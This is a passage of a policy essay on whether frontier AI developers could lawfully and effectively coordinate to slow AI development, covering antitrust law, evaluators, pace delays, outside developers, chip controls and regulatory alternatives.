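On the day of Lehane's disclosure, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson gave the Trump administration's first public reaction to the idea of an exemption. He said he was speaking for himself and that the president would set AI policy. But he said "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thought the regulations would protect established companies from challengers, and that everyone should be deeply suspicious of the combination (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

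Congress was less uniformly hostile. Gold (2026) reported that senators had sought to add an AI antitrust exemption to a defense bill.

Subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September. *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* is a proposed class action in a federal court in northern California. The four plaintiffs want an injunction and triple damages. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that they rely almost entirely on public statements by the companies' executives. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's reply as an acceptance, and argue that Lehane then confirmed the deal. They cite no internal documents, confidential witnesses or meeting minutes, and they do not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

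The plaintiffs emphasize the request for a waiver. They argue that a company that asks whether its conduct would be legal must see that conduct as coordination, and that going ahead without an answer shows intent. But a company may ask for permission to have a conversation it has not yet had, and Altman's refusal to wait is also consistent with OpenAI slowing down alone. Lehane's remark is stronger evidence because it concerns actual contact between rivals, but the plaintiffs would still need to show that the contact led to an agreement about pace.

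When Stan described the case on 20 September, it had not gone beyond the complaint. No judge had decided whether the public statements were enough for the case to proceed or whether the companies had broken the law.

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed President Trump's one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which left the companies to supervise themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The accord provides for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and leaves room for later laws. Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start".

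A moral obligation has little influence on a company deciding whether to cheat, and the accord does not limit how fast companies can develop AI. On the day of the signing, OpenAI announced many new products designed to act more independently.

The companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration remained unsympathetic and called the request "moat-digging", business slang for keeping competitors away from a profitable company. The remark repeats Ferguson's suspicion and suggests that the companies could not count on the government to approve a pact they wrote themselves.

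The threat of antitrust lawsuits also affects what kind of pact developers could write because, as Felstead noted, the terms that would make a pause work would also prove an agreement in court. That leaves developers with the vaguest form of coordination, which is the easiest to cheat on.

### Evaluators as a means of catching cheats

Amodei described embedded evaluators as the key to verifying any commitment on pace. An evaluator with an employee's access could read internal plans, talk to researchers and see how the company divides its computing power. The evaluator would not have to infer a secret training run from the quality of later models, the way Stigler's cartel members infer discounts from lost customers.

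An evaluator could also tell rivals whether a licensee has kept to the limit without revealing its secrets, such as how its next model works. Price cartels have used intermediaries in this way. The European makers of organic peroxides, chemicals used in plastics, paid the Swiss consultancy AC-Treuhand to collect their sales figures and calculate who had departed from the agreed quotas. The European Commission fined the consultancy a symbolic €1,000 in 2003 for its role. An evaluator that told rival AI companies whether each had kept to a private pact on pace could face a similar accusation.

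On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give such access to a team from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. It was also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic said evaluators need expertise and independence, which rules out owning shares in the company they assess.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, a question close to the one that a pace agreement would raise. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish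 its main conclusions about risk, say that Anthropic had removed evidence and describe in general terms what was missing.

Publishing the details might have accelerated the race, and readers at least know that METR saw them. But a rival that wants to check Anthropic's pace has to rely on METR's judgment. METR also reports that much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its staff and Anthropic's were very uncertain about what it showed overall. So even an evaluator with good access may be unable to tell how fast a company is moving. A simple limit, such as a ban on training runs above a certain size, would be easier to check than a limit on progress itself.

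The evaluator must also be free to report what it finds. In the earlier example, a company with a δ of 0.90 complies only if it has at least a 50% chance of discovery. Suppose evaluators would notice a secret run 80% of the time, but the company could keep the finding from the other members half the time. The other members would then have only a 40% chance of learning about the run in time, so the company would cheat. METR's right to disclose that something is missing reduces this danger, because an unexplained gap would itself alarm the other members.

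An evaluator at one company can report only on that company, so every member would have to admit one on similar terms. Otherwise, rivals could most closely watch the companies that admitted evaluators, and companies with something to hide could stay outside the arrangement.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Amodei returned to the subject on 30 November, when he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in which he called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

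A company with a three-month lead loses half of that lead if it falls six weeks behind schedule and its rivals don't slow down.

The effect on dangerous capabilities may be far smaller. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports an estimate from the AI Futures Project's model that the delay pushes back the arrival of such capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. On these figures, the company postpones training by 14 to 21 days for each day it delays dangerous capabilities. Anthropic continued its other research during the delay, so it could keep improving its methods and use them when training began.

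If the estimate is right, the delay also set Anthropic back less than Amodei's comparison suggests, at least in the race towards the most powerful systems. The company may still have lost customers by making them wait for the next model. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, pointed out that Anthropic was also making other sacrifices, including moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. The estimate for the pretraining delay doesn't include those.

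Other limits on pace might achieve more. Anthropic also said that, as an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop its successors. According to Lifland, such a wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei suggested that the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first. The group expects a wait of that length to delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months.

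A waiting period would have its own detection problem. Outsiders can eventually see that a company has released no new model, but only insiders can tell whether its researchers have been using an unreleased one.

### Support without a pact

The companies' leaders came closer to a common position in September than ever before, but that does not show they made an agreement. Four executives can each believe the industry should slow down, and say so on the same day, without promising each other anything.

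The companies had other reasons to agree publicly. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first in public may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it didn't choose, with elections 51 days away and members of Congress demanding action. Companies give up little by agreeing publicly under that kind of pressure. A company that expected its rivals to slow down might welcome the chance to gain on them.

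Anthropic's delay is stronger evidence of a willingness to slow down, because the company gave something up. But Amodei describes the steps Anthropic took as voluntary and unilateral, and a company that waits regardless of what its rivals do has no cartel agreement with them to enforce. Anthropic also answered Sacks's dare to some extent, since it did not wait for the government.

The companies published no limit that any of them could have broken, so the episode is weak evidence about whether an agreement on pace would hold. It is better evidence of why such an agreement is hard to make. The companies had no accepted measure of pace, they disagreed with much of the administration about their motives, and the talks that might have settled the terms exposed them to a lawsuit within days.

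A better test would be for each company to delay on condition that the others do too, with evaluators at every company to confirm it. If the companies kept to the delay even when one was about to take the lead, that would suggest the calculation about the secret prize is too pessimistic. Anthropic's own delay is a small chance to watch for such restraint, because its rivals know that it does not plan to start pretraining before January.

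## What developers outside the agreement would do

Even if every licensee kept its promises, the agreement would bind only its members. An outsider might be a company without a licence, a developer in another country or a group that builds on openly released models. Collusion would help these outsiders, because high prices would make it more profitable to enter the market and a slower frontier would make it easier to catch up.

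Price-fixing can draw more developers into the race. In a simple example, each company must spend $2 billion a year to stay in the market, and the industry's yearly earnings before that cost are $10 billion if the companies compete and $20 billion if they fix prices. If anyone may enter, newcomers keep arriving until an equal share of the earnings just covers the cost. That happens at five companies under competition and ten under price-fixing, so the extra $10 billion pays for five more development programmes. In the earlier race example, where each company divides its resources between speed and safety, going from five companies to ten raises the chance of disaster from 44% to 47%.

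### Entry in past cartels

Newcomers have ended many cartels. In case studies of nineteen industries, entry was the main cause of just over a third of the breakdowns, while cheating caused fewer than a tenth. Griffin (1989) found that new producers or substitute products contributed to a third of the collapses among 54 international cartels. Suslow (2005) attributed a smaller share to entry, about 16% of 71 cartel episodes, in a sample where the Second World War was the most common cause of breakdown.

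American salt producers repeatedly tried to fix prices in the nineteenth century, but each attempt failed within a year or two because new producers could enter the market too easily. Shipping cartels were better at defending themselves. Scott Morton (1997) studied 47 attempts to enter their routes and found that members sometimes accepted the newcomer and sometimes started a price war, which might last three months and halve the price. Licensed AI developers could fight a start-up this way, but a price war would work poorly against open-weight models, because customers pay only for the computing needed to run them.

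Other cartels turned to governments for protection, such as export tariffs on potash. A licensing regime would give AI developers that kind of protection from the start.

Havell found in a thesis that cartels with more companies joining and leaving were less likely to break down, and that these companies were mostly small members of large cartels. A small outsider may matter more in AI than in most industries, though, because one strong model can supply everyone who downloads it.

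*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2011) distinguishes cartels that antitrust authorities broke up from those that ended because of cheating, quarrels or new competitors. A cartel's risk of ending from any cause rose after 1995, when the authorities stepped up enforcement. Authorities would be less likely to break up an AI agreement that had government approval, but approval alone would not protect it from outsiders.

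### The arithmetic of catching up

Let an outsider start six months behind, measured in months of progress at the leaders' old pace. If the leaders halve their pace and the outsider continues at full speed, it gains half a month on them every month and draws level after 12 months. An outsider that depends on copying the leaders will slow down when they do. If it falls to three-quarters speed, it gains only a quarter of a month every month and needs 24 months. The general formula is

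time to draw level = gap ÷ (outsider's pace − leaders' pace),

and an outsider that is no faster than the leaders never catches up.

The table adds a dangerous capability that lies 24 months of progress beyond today's best model.

| Leaders' pace | Outsider's pace | Months until the outsider draws level | Months until anyone reaches the capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | Never | 24 |
| Half | Full | 12 | 30 |
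| Half | Three-quarters | 24 | 40 |
| Half | Half | Never | 48 |

If an outsider continues at full speed, the agreement delays the capability by only six months, the size of the original lead. Even if the leaders slowed down more, the delay would not grow, because the outsider would still reach the capability after 30 months.

Assuming a fixed three-quarters speed probably overstates how fast a copier would move, because it has less to copy as it catches up. An outsider's own research might move at a quarter of the leaders' old pace, with copying adding speed in proportion to the gap. If this outsider stays six months behind while the leaders move at full speed, the gap shrinks towards two months of progress when they halve their pace, and stays there. The leaders can then remain slow and still be ahead, but their lead is uncomfortably small.

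### One outsider in the race example

In the race example, the chance of disaster is 44% when five companies compete separately. A group with no rivals and no reason to hurry can bring it close to zero. If four of the companies act as one project and the fifth stays outside, the two sides behave like two racers and the chance is 33%.

The result is a little better if the four keep separate projects and agree only on a common speed. With four chances of winning, they can take more care. Each puts 23% of its resources into speed, the outsider puts in 41%, and the overall chance of disaster is 29%. A single outsider therefore cancels roughly two thirds to three quarters of what complete coordination could achieve.

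More outsiders can cancel the rest of the benefit. If the four-company project faces four outsiders, there are five racers again and the chance returns to 44%. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American frontier companies with dozens of strong Chinese developers. But the five-racer example exaggerates the effect of outsiders because it treats every racer as equally capable.

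### How far behind the outsiders are

Six months is near the middle of current estimates. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 index points, since January. The frontier has been rising by about 14 points a year, and at that rate 8 points would take nearly seven months, so the estimate depends partly on whether the gap is measured by dates or by points. Epoch AI also found that between 2023 and the end of 2025, Chinese models were an average of seven months behind American ones, and never less than four.

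Government testers have reached similar figures. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that this Chinese open-weight model, released in June 2026, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. In the spring, CAISI had put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind the frontier. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute reports a gap of 4 to 7 months in hacking skills, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

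Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the gap between the top American and Chinese models as almost completely closed, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, puts it at around 3%. But percentages make a lead look small. Epoch AI's 8 points are only about 5% of the leading models' scores that spring, yet they represent months of work.

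How close outside developers are to the frontier also depends on the task. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that in July Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, beat the best American models in tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it well below the newest frontier models at hacking.

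The gap may now be widening. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that Chinese developers could drop up to nine months behind. The forecasting group Sentinel gives a 73% chance that a Chinese model will match Anthropic's Fable 5, released in June 2026, by March 2027. If the gap is between four and nine months, leaders who slowed to half pace would lose their lead to outsiders moving at full speed in 8 to 18 months.

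### What it costs to follow

Following the frontier takes much less computation than leading it. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates of the arithmetic operations in two training runs. Epoch AI calls its GPT-5 estimate speculative. The last two columns are rough conversions, assuming a chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour.

| Model | Release | Index score | Operations | Cost of the run | Chips needed for a three-month run |
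|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 150 | 66 trillion trillion | $92 million | 21,000 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 148 | 5.8 trillion trillion | $8 million | 1,900 |

Moonshot came within two points of OpenAI's score less than six months later, with about an eleventh of the computation. The training costs leave out staff, data and failed experiments, so nobody could build a frontier company for $8 million. The leaders also spend much more than the cost of a single run suggests. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. By comparison, Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest over $53 billion in three years, or about $4.4 billion a quarter.

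Some outsiders are finding it easier to raise money. Z.ai had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, but CAISI notes that its market value rose from $7 billion when it listed in January 2026 to $65 billion in July. High cartel prices would give investors another reason to back such companies.

### Whether licences and chip controls could keep outsiders out

A licensing authority could stop most domestic newcomers, because large data centres are hard to hide. Foreign developers are harder to stop. America already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, concludes that the restrictions have left China with a large and growing shortage of computing power. Chinese chipmakers can't fill the gap yet. The consultant Paul Triolo told Egypt Independent that AI developers who turn to them "can't get the volume".

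Chinese developers have found partial ways around the shortage. They rent computing power abroad, and American officials say DeepSeek trained its V4 model on smuggled Nvidia chips, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. American companies also accuse Chinese developers of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Chip controls do little against distillation. A follower's training run is also easier to hide than a leader's because it uses fewer chips. On the rough figures above, an inspector looking for a site with 21,000 chips could miss one with 1,900.

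The controls also encourage China to make its own chips. *Where Are They Now*, from the newsletter Eye on China, puts the country's self-sufficiency in AI chips at 41% in 2025, up from less than 10% in 2020. A regime that restrains outsiders by limiting their access to foreign chips may therefore work for only a few years.

Controls can help even if they only slow outsiders down, because the licensees can go about as slowly as the fastest outsider without losing their lead. In the catch-up example, slowing the outsider from full speed to three-quarters doubles the time it takes to catch up, and slowing it to half speed lets the licensees keep their reduced pace indefinitely.

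The licensed developers could also slow outsiders by making their own models harder to copy. *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), an article from Fudan University in China, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already coordinate against distillation, which it calls a widely accepted industry technique. A joint defence against copying protects the companies' profits and also extends how long a slowdown can last.

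If outsiders were reliably kept out, the licensees would lose the extra reason an incumbent has to innovate before an entrant does (the efficiency effect). Their future profits would also be more dependable, which would give them more reason to protect their licences.

The disadvantage of removing outsiders is that the cartel could get away with more. Licensees can't charge whatever they like if customers can switch to an open-weight model. Outsiders also show regulators what is technically possible, as independent firms did in the American smog case. Without them, the authority would have to control prices and check the licensees' technical claims itself.

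Partial exclusion of outside developers could protect the licensees from small competitors enough to let them overcharge, but still leave them feeling that they had to race one strong foreign developer.

### The objection about rival states

Many opponents of a slowdown say it would give China the lead. Events in June 2026 give them some support. The Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 while Anthropic's Fable 5 was temporarily unavailable. According to China AI Dispatch's *The Daily Driver* (2026), users in a blind coding comparison ranked GLM-5.2 second only to Fable 5, which made it the best model anyone could use at the time. It also cost about a sixth as much as GPT-5.5. The Washington Post's *As China advances in AI, Trump faces a new test* describes how American officials, worried about hackers, delayed the release of new models by several weeks while Chinese developers advanced.

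That episode involved a delay in release, though, and American companies could keep improving their models in private. Delaying release can even hold back developers that copy a model by training on its answers, since they need access to it first. A limit on research, by contrast, would put the American companies' lead at risk.

The catch-up example supports part of the objection. Leaders who stayed at half pace would lose first place in a year or two unless the outsiders also slowed down. The agreement would therefore change who reaches the dangerous capability first, but it would not make the outsider get there any sooner. An outsider working at full speed would reach it after 30 months whether or not the leaders slowed down, and one that depended on copying would reach it after 40.

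This assumes that the outsider gains no money from the slowdown. A cartel that raised prices while slowing its research would push customers towards the outsider's models, and the outsider could use the revenue to speed up. Doctorow (2026), in *AI’s big beasts aren’t really scared of their products*, adds that even customers who distrust Chinese models could distil them into models they do trust. Some outsiders may not need the revenue. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a commission that advises the US Congress, describes a Chinese strategy of open models and rapid adoption with sustained state support.

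How much the objection matters depends on which outcome one considers worst. A slowdown that gives up the lead could be worse than the race if the worst outcome is a hostile government with the strongest AI. But if the worst outcome is an AI that nobody can control, being first offers little protection, and the rival government has its own reason to slow down.

The global understanding that Amodei wants would have to include China. China has many developers, but one government has considerable power over all of them, which may make their number less of an obstacle. In January 2026 Beijing told domestic companies not to buy Nvidia's H200 chips unless necessary, according to Eye on China, and by late April Nvidia had sold none there. A government that can do this could probably also enforce a limit on training. But Beijing was using its power to reduce China's dependence on American technology,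 which is not evidence that it wants to slow AI development.

The licensees could also slow down for a limited time. Working at half pace for six months would use up three months of a six-month lead. Doing so for a full year would use up the whole lead, unless chip controls or less copying also slowed the outsiders.

### Whether outsiders would be less careful

A developer outside the agreement has no licence to lose, and the model by Armstrong and colleagues suggests that a developer that knows it is behind has more reason to take risks. But followers can copy the leaders' safety methods and learn from their accidents. Newcomers can also raise standards. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and in 2025 it received the highest grade in the Future of Life Institute's safety index. A licensing regime that closed the market in 2020 would have kept it out.

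The best published comparison, by CAISI, favours the American companies that would probably receive licences. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models CAISI tested. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused in ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software. AI agents running on GLM-5.2 were also easier to hijack with instructions hidden in an email or document than agents running on the American models.

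The outsiders' models differed from one another in the same tests. GLM-5.2 answered fewer of the sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models, and it was probably harder to hijack than other open-weight models.

These tests mainly measure protection against misuse and give little evidence about whether a developer would lose control of a much stronger system. The likely licensees don't have a clean record on control either, as the Hugging Face incident showed. Z.ai published no results of its own on safeguards or hijacking, so developers outside the agreement may be doing safety work that nobody else can see, or they may be doing very little.

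Open release adds a danger however careful the developer is. UK AISI points out that anyone with a model's weights can remove its safeguards, and that the developer cannot monitor or withdraw the copies. But open weights also help independent researchers, who need them for some kinds of safety work.

Defenders can use a closed model to find and repair weaknesses before an open model matches it. If only the leaders slowed down, defenders would have less time to do this. Suppose that, at full speed, the leaders are three months from a hacking capability and the outsider is nine months from it. Defenders then have six months to prepare. If only the leaders halve their pace, they reach the capability after six months, and defenders have three months to prepare.

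Licensing also affects which outsiders remain. It is most effective at keeping out domestic start-ups, which would have had to obey the country's safety rules anyway, and least effective against foreign developers and people who modify downloaded models in private. The outsiders who benefit from the cartel's high prices and slow pace could therefore be less careful than its members, even if newcomers in general are not.

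## Whether a regulator could deliver the restraint without a cartel

A licensing authority already decides who may build frontier models. It could also decide how fast licensees may develop them and how safe each model must be, and let licensees compete on everything else. In the two-company illustration, the chance of disaster is 33% when the companies race and 5% when each puts only 5% of its resources into speed. The risk is the same whether the companies agree on that limit or an authority imposes it. The case for collusion therefore depends on whether companies would choose a better limit than an authority would, or keep to their own limit more reliably than to an imposed one.

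### Who sets the pace and who keeps the money

A cartel would choose the pace that suits its members. A regulator could also consider the harm to everyone else and what customers lose by waiting, but a government eager to stay ahead of China might choose a faster pace than the companies would. In 2026 the Trump administration dismissed the companies' request to slow down together, according to Law360.

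The authority has a clearer advantage over a cartel in how the profit is shared. If it limits the pace of development and forbids price-fixing, competition passes much of the profit on to customers. Scarce licences would still be valuable, but the government could auction them. A company that pays $30 billion up front for a licence worth $40 billion still loses $40 billion of future profit if the authority withdraws it. The auction therefore gives the public most of the licence's value without weakening the company's reason to be careful. However, the highest bidder may be the company most determined to win the race.

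The authority could also give licensees more to lose by requiring a bond, a deposit that a licensee forfeits after a serious accident. A developer with a competitive licence worth $40 billion and a $120 billion bond would have as much to lose as the holder of the cartel licence that halved the risk of an accident in the earlier example. A bond that large would take nearly all of Anthropic's cash and short-term investments, so a real one would have to be smaller.

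### What the companies know

Companies can notice and respond to dangers faster than governments can. Their researchers may see a dangerous capability months before anyone outside does, and an executive can stop a training run the same day. Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* describes the "pacing problem", in which technology changes faster than the law can adapt. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor of the House of Representatives by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

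A regulator with standing powers would not need a new law for each decision. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* recounts that American officials placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026 and lifted them after 18 days. This shows that a government can act quickly, but not that it can judge the danger well.

The regulator's gap in knowledge is harder to close. A regulator can demand reports and place evaluators inside the companies, but a company may hide more from a regulator that can punish it than from a partner in a pact. American aviation partly solves this problem by having pilots report their own mistakes to the space agency NASA, which removes their names before sharing the reports. A cartel has an information problem too, because each member gains if the others believe its models are safe and their own are not.

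How much the authority must know depends on the rule. A cap on the size of training runs is easy to apply but soon becomes outdated. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* discusses a more flexible regime in which the government assesses risk. Companies would have a reason to adopt AI methods that were safer but ten times less efficient, and they could advance when they had strong evidence of safety. The group thinks this would be ideal if done well. But risk assessment is subjective, so the regime would be more vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government.

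### Enforcement and capture

An authority can punish a cheat more severely than rivals can. In the earlier example of a secret training run, withdrawing the cheat's licence instead of restarting the race lowers the chance of detection needed to deter cheating from 63% to 50%. Adding a fine worth half the prize lowers it to 33%. Members of an illegal pact also can't ask a court to enforce it.

The authority's rules bind every domestic developer but not foreign ones. However, a government can negotiate with other governments and offer them things that companies can't, such as access to chips.

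The main risk is that the licensees would capture the authority, since it would depend on them for information. In 1971 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then controlled American air fares, let three airlines agree to fly fewer planes on transcontinental routes. An AI authority could similarly end up organising a cartel for the industry.

Legalising collusion would not avoid this danger, because the cartel would still need the licensing authority to keep newcomers out. The cartel would also have more profit to protect and would lobby as a group. However, companies would have more to gain from capturing an authority that sets the pace than one that only issues licences. A published limit that applies to everyone is harder to weaken unnoticed than a private judgement about each company's risk.

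### Why safety is a weak defence in court

Companies can't simply plead safety, as shown by the engineers' case, *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), which Felstead recounts. The society forbade its members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. It argued that engineers who competed on price would do inferior and dangerous work, much as supporters of a slowdown argue that racing developers will neglect testing. The Supreme Court called this argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", America's main antitrust statute.

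Under the ruling, a court may ask whether an agreement helps or harms competition, but not whether competition itself is bad. The justices pointed out that badly made cars, drugs and aircraft parts can also do serious harm. An industry that believes it is too dangerous for competition has to ask Congress for an exemption.

This limits what companies can gain from the **rule of reason**, under which a court weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. A shared safety test can help buyers compare models, and a court can count that as a benefit. A joint pause mainly protects people who aren't customers, and a court might give that protection no weight even if it agreed to hear the companies' reasons.

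Felstead compares the legal risk of four versions of Alaga and Schuett's pause. A company that pauses on its own faces little risk, while companies that sign an agreement to pause face considerable risk. Separate contracts with a common auditor are easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still stop another's work. A pause required by law would not violate antitrust law.

*Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, looks for a form of self-regulation that the same case law would allow. Courts have sometimes applied the rule of reason to professional standards that they would otherwise have condemned outright. A ban on building unsafe AI might qualify for this treatment if a professional body issued it, if it did not directly affect price or output, and if it corrected a market failure, such as clients knowing less than engineers.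 The paper calls this argument plausible but does not claim that it would win. AI engineers would also need a body comparable to the American Medical Association, and a limit on the pace of development would probably fail the output condition.

Hua and Belfield examine Article 101 of the EU treaty, which prohibits anticompetitive agreements but exempts some that promote technical or economic progress. To qualify, an agreement must also give consumers a fair share of the benefit, impose only indispensable restrictions, and preserve substantial competition. A common testing standard could meet those conditions, but a pause covering every leading developer would be hard to reconcile with the last one. An American exemption would be no defence in Europe.

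### Reviews and research ventures

Companies can ask the US Justice Department whether it intends to challenge a plan, and the department answers in a **business review letter**. Singh proposes such a review for Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave more than 40 companies exclusive access to Claude Mythos to find and fix security flaws. The review could limit what the companies tell one another, how long their access stays exclusive and what they use the model for.

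Such reviews often take months, which Just Security considers too slow for urgent dangers. But Singh notes that the department worked faster for medical suppliers during the COVID-19 pandemic. A letter does not rule out later enforcement or stop customers from suing, as they did in *Buist v. Anthropic*.

General guidance would spare companies from having to ask about every project. American antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. In *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*, Abbott (2026), a former general counsel of the Federal Trade Commission, asks for new guidelines that protect joint safety testing and technical standards, but not bare agreements on price, output, wages or the division of customers.

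**Research joint-venture law** offers firmer protection for a narrower range of work. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 guarantees qualifying ventures a rule-of-reason review. A venture that notifies the authorities and later loses a lawsuit can limit its liability to actual damages instead of triple damages. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) thinks the act would probably cover companies that design safety tests together. But the act requires a contract, and it excludes agreements to restrict output or divide the market. Felstead suggests amending it to allow pauses that address a demonstrable risk, under a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process.

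### The Banks–Schiff bill

The fourth route is a **narrow statutory exemption**. U.S. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed one in the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). They presented the bill mainly as a way for American companies to share information about foreign copying of their models and other threats.

The bill would also make it legal for companies to agree to delay or limit the development, training or release of AI if their only purpose was to reduce listed risks, including biological weapons, loss of human control and AI that improves itself dangerously. The summary in the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026) mentions only limits on deployment, but the bill also covers training.

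The companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before they began, but they would not need its approval. If someone sued, the companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that at most an insubstantial part of their conduct served another purpose. The Attorney General could seek to stop the agreement if the companies failed to prove this or if the agreement was likely to increase the listed risks overall.

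These safeguards are serious, but they leave gaps. The bill expressly denies protection to price-fixing and market division only in its provision on sharing information, not in the one on delays. A pact that openly fixed prices should still fail the test of purpose, but one that kept better models off the market could raise prices without mentioning them. The notice would be secret, so customers might never learn of the pact. The bill also sets no time limit on a delay and does not require companies to spend the time on safety work.

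Just Security's article, whose authors' organisation advised the bill's sponsors, defends the bill. It gives the example of companies that would like to let the government test new models for more than 30 days but fear falling behind if they do so alone. An exemption would let these companies agree on a longer period, but a licensing authority could require one without any agreement among them.

The sponsors introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, as S. 5105 in the Senate and H.R. 9914 in the House. The House version went to the Judiciary Committee, and in August the bill tracker FastDemocracy listed no further action (*Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, 2026). Gold reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence policy bill earlier in the year, before further negotiations. Even the 2015 cybersecurity law on which the Banks–Schiff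 bill is modelled needed renewal. In November, DiMolfetta's *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections* (2026) reported that the law's temporary extension would expire the next month.

### What antitrust specialists prefer

Most of the specialists whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted in November preferred guidance, perhaps through prompt business review letters, to an exemption. One worried that Congress would write rules that technology soon made obsolete. Another wanted the government to regulate frontier AI directly, and a third thought a standards organisation could work within existing law. The respondents were invited and were not a representative sample, so their reasons matter more than how many held each view.

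One respondent also warned that agencies lack the mandate and expertise to trade competition against safety, and that *Professional Engineers* may forbid it. If so, guidance can protect shared tests and incident reports, but a binding agreement to slow down needs a statute. Congress would then have to decide whether the companies or a regulator should set the limit.

An antitrust exemption is attractive as a stopgap because it is easier to enact, requiring no new agency and no decision about the right pace of development. Even Hanley and Rao, who distrust the companies' request, see a place for structured safety talks until there is "real leadership" in Washington. But a temporary exemption would give the companies a reason to resist the regulator meant to replace it.

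### Policies that need no agreement between companies

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation, regulation of resources, commitment devices and a cautious public developer can each improve matters in some circumstances. None of these policies requires rivals to agree on anything. The simple race example, with its invented payoffs, helps show when each might work.

**Fewer licences** help only modestly, as the earlier comparison of five companies with three showed.

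**Limits on resources**, such as a cap on chips, delay AGI, but their effect on safety depends on how many companies are racing. In the earlier example, extra resources made companies more careful in a race between two and less careful in a race among five, so a cap would make a crowded race safer but could make a two-company race more dangerous.

**Commitment devices** let a company bind itself in advance. If one of two companies can publicly commit to a speed, its best choice is 28% instead of 33%. Its rival then has less to fear and chooses 32%. Both companies expect to do slightly better, and the chance of disaster falls from 33% to 30%.

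A forfeitable bond can achieve more. If a safe win is worth 1 and an authority tells both companies to put only 5% into speed, each can gain about 0.17 by cheating. A bond of that size removes the temptation if the authority catches all cheating. If it catches half, the bond has to be twice as large.

**A cautious public developer** helps most if it replaces a company. Suppose it has the same resources as a company and always puts 10% of them into speed.

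| Developers in the race | Speed each company chooses | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Two companies | 33% | 33% |
| Two companies and a public developer | 36% | 33% |
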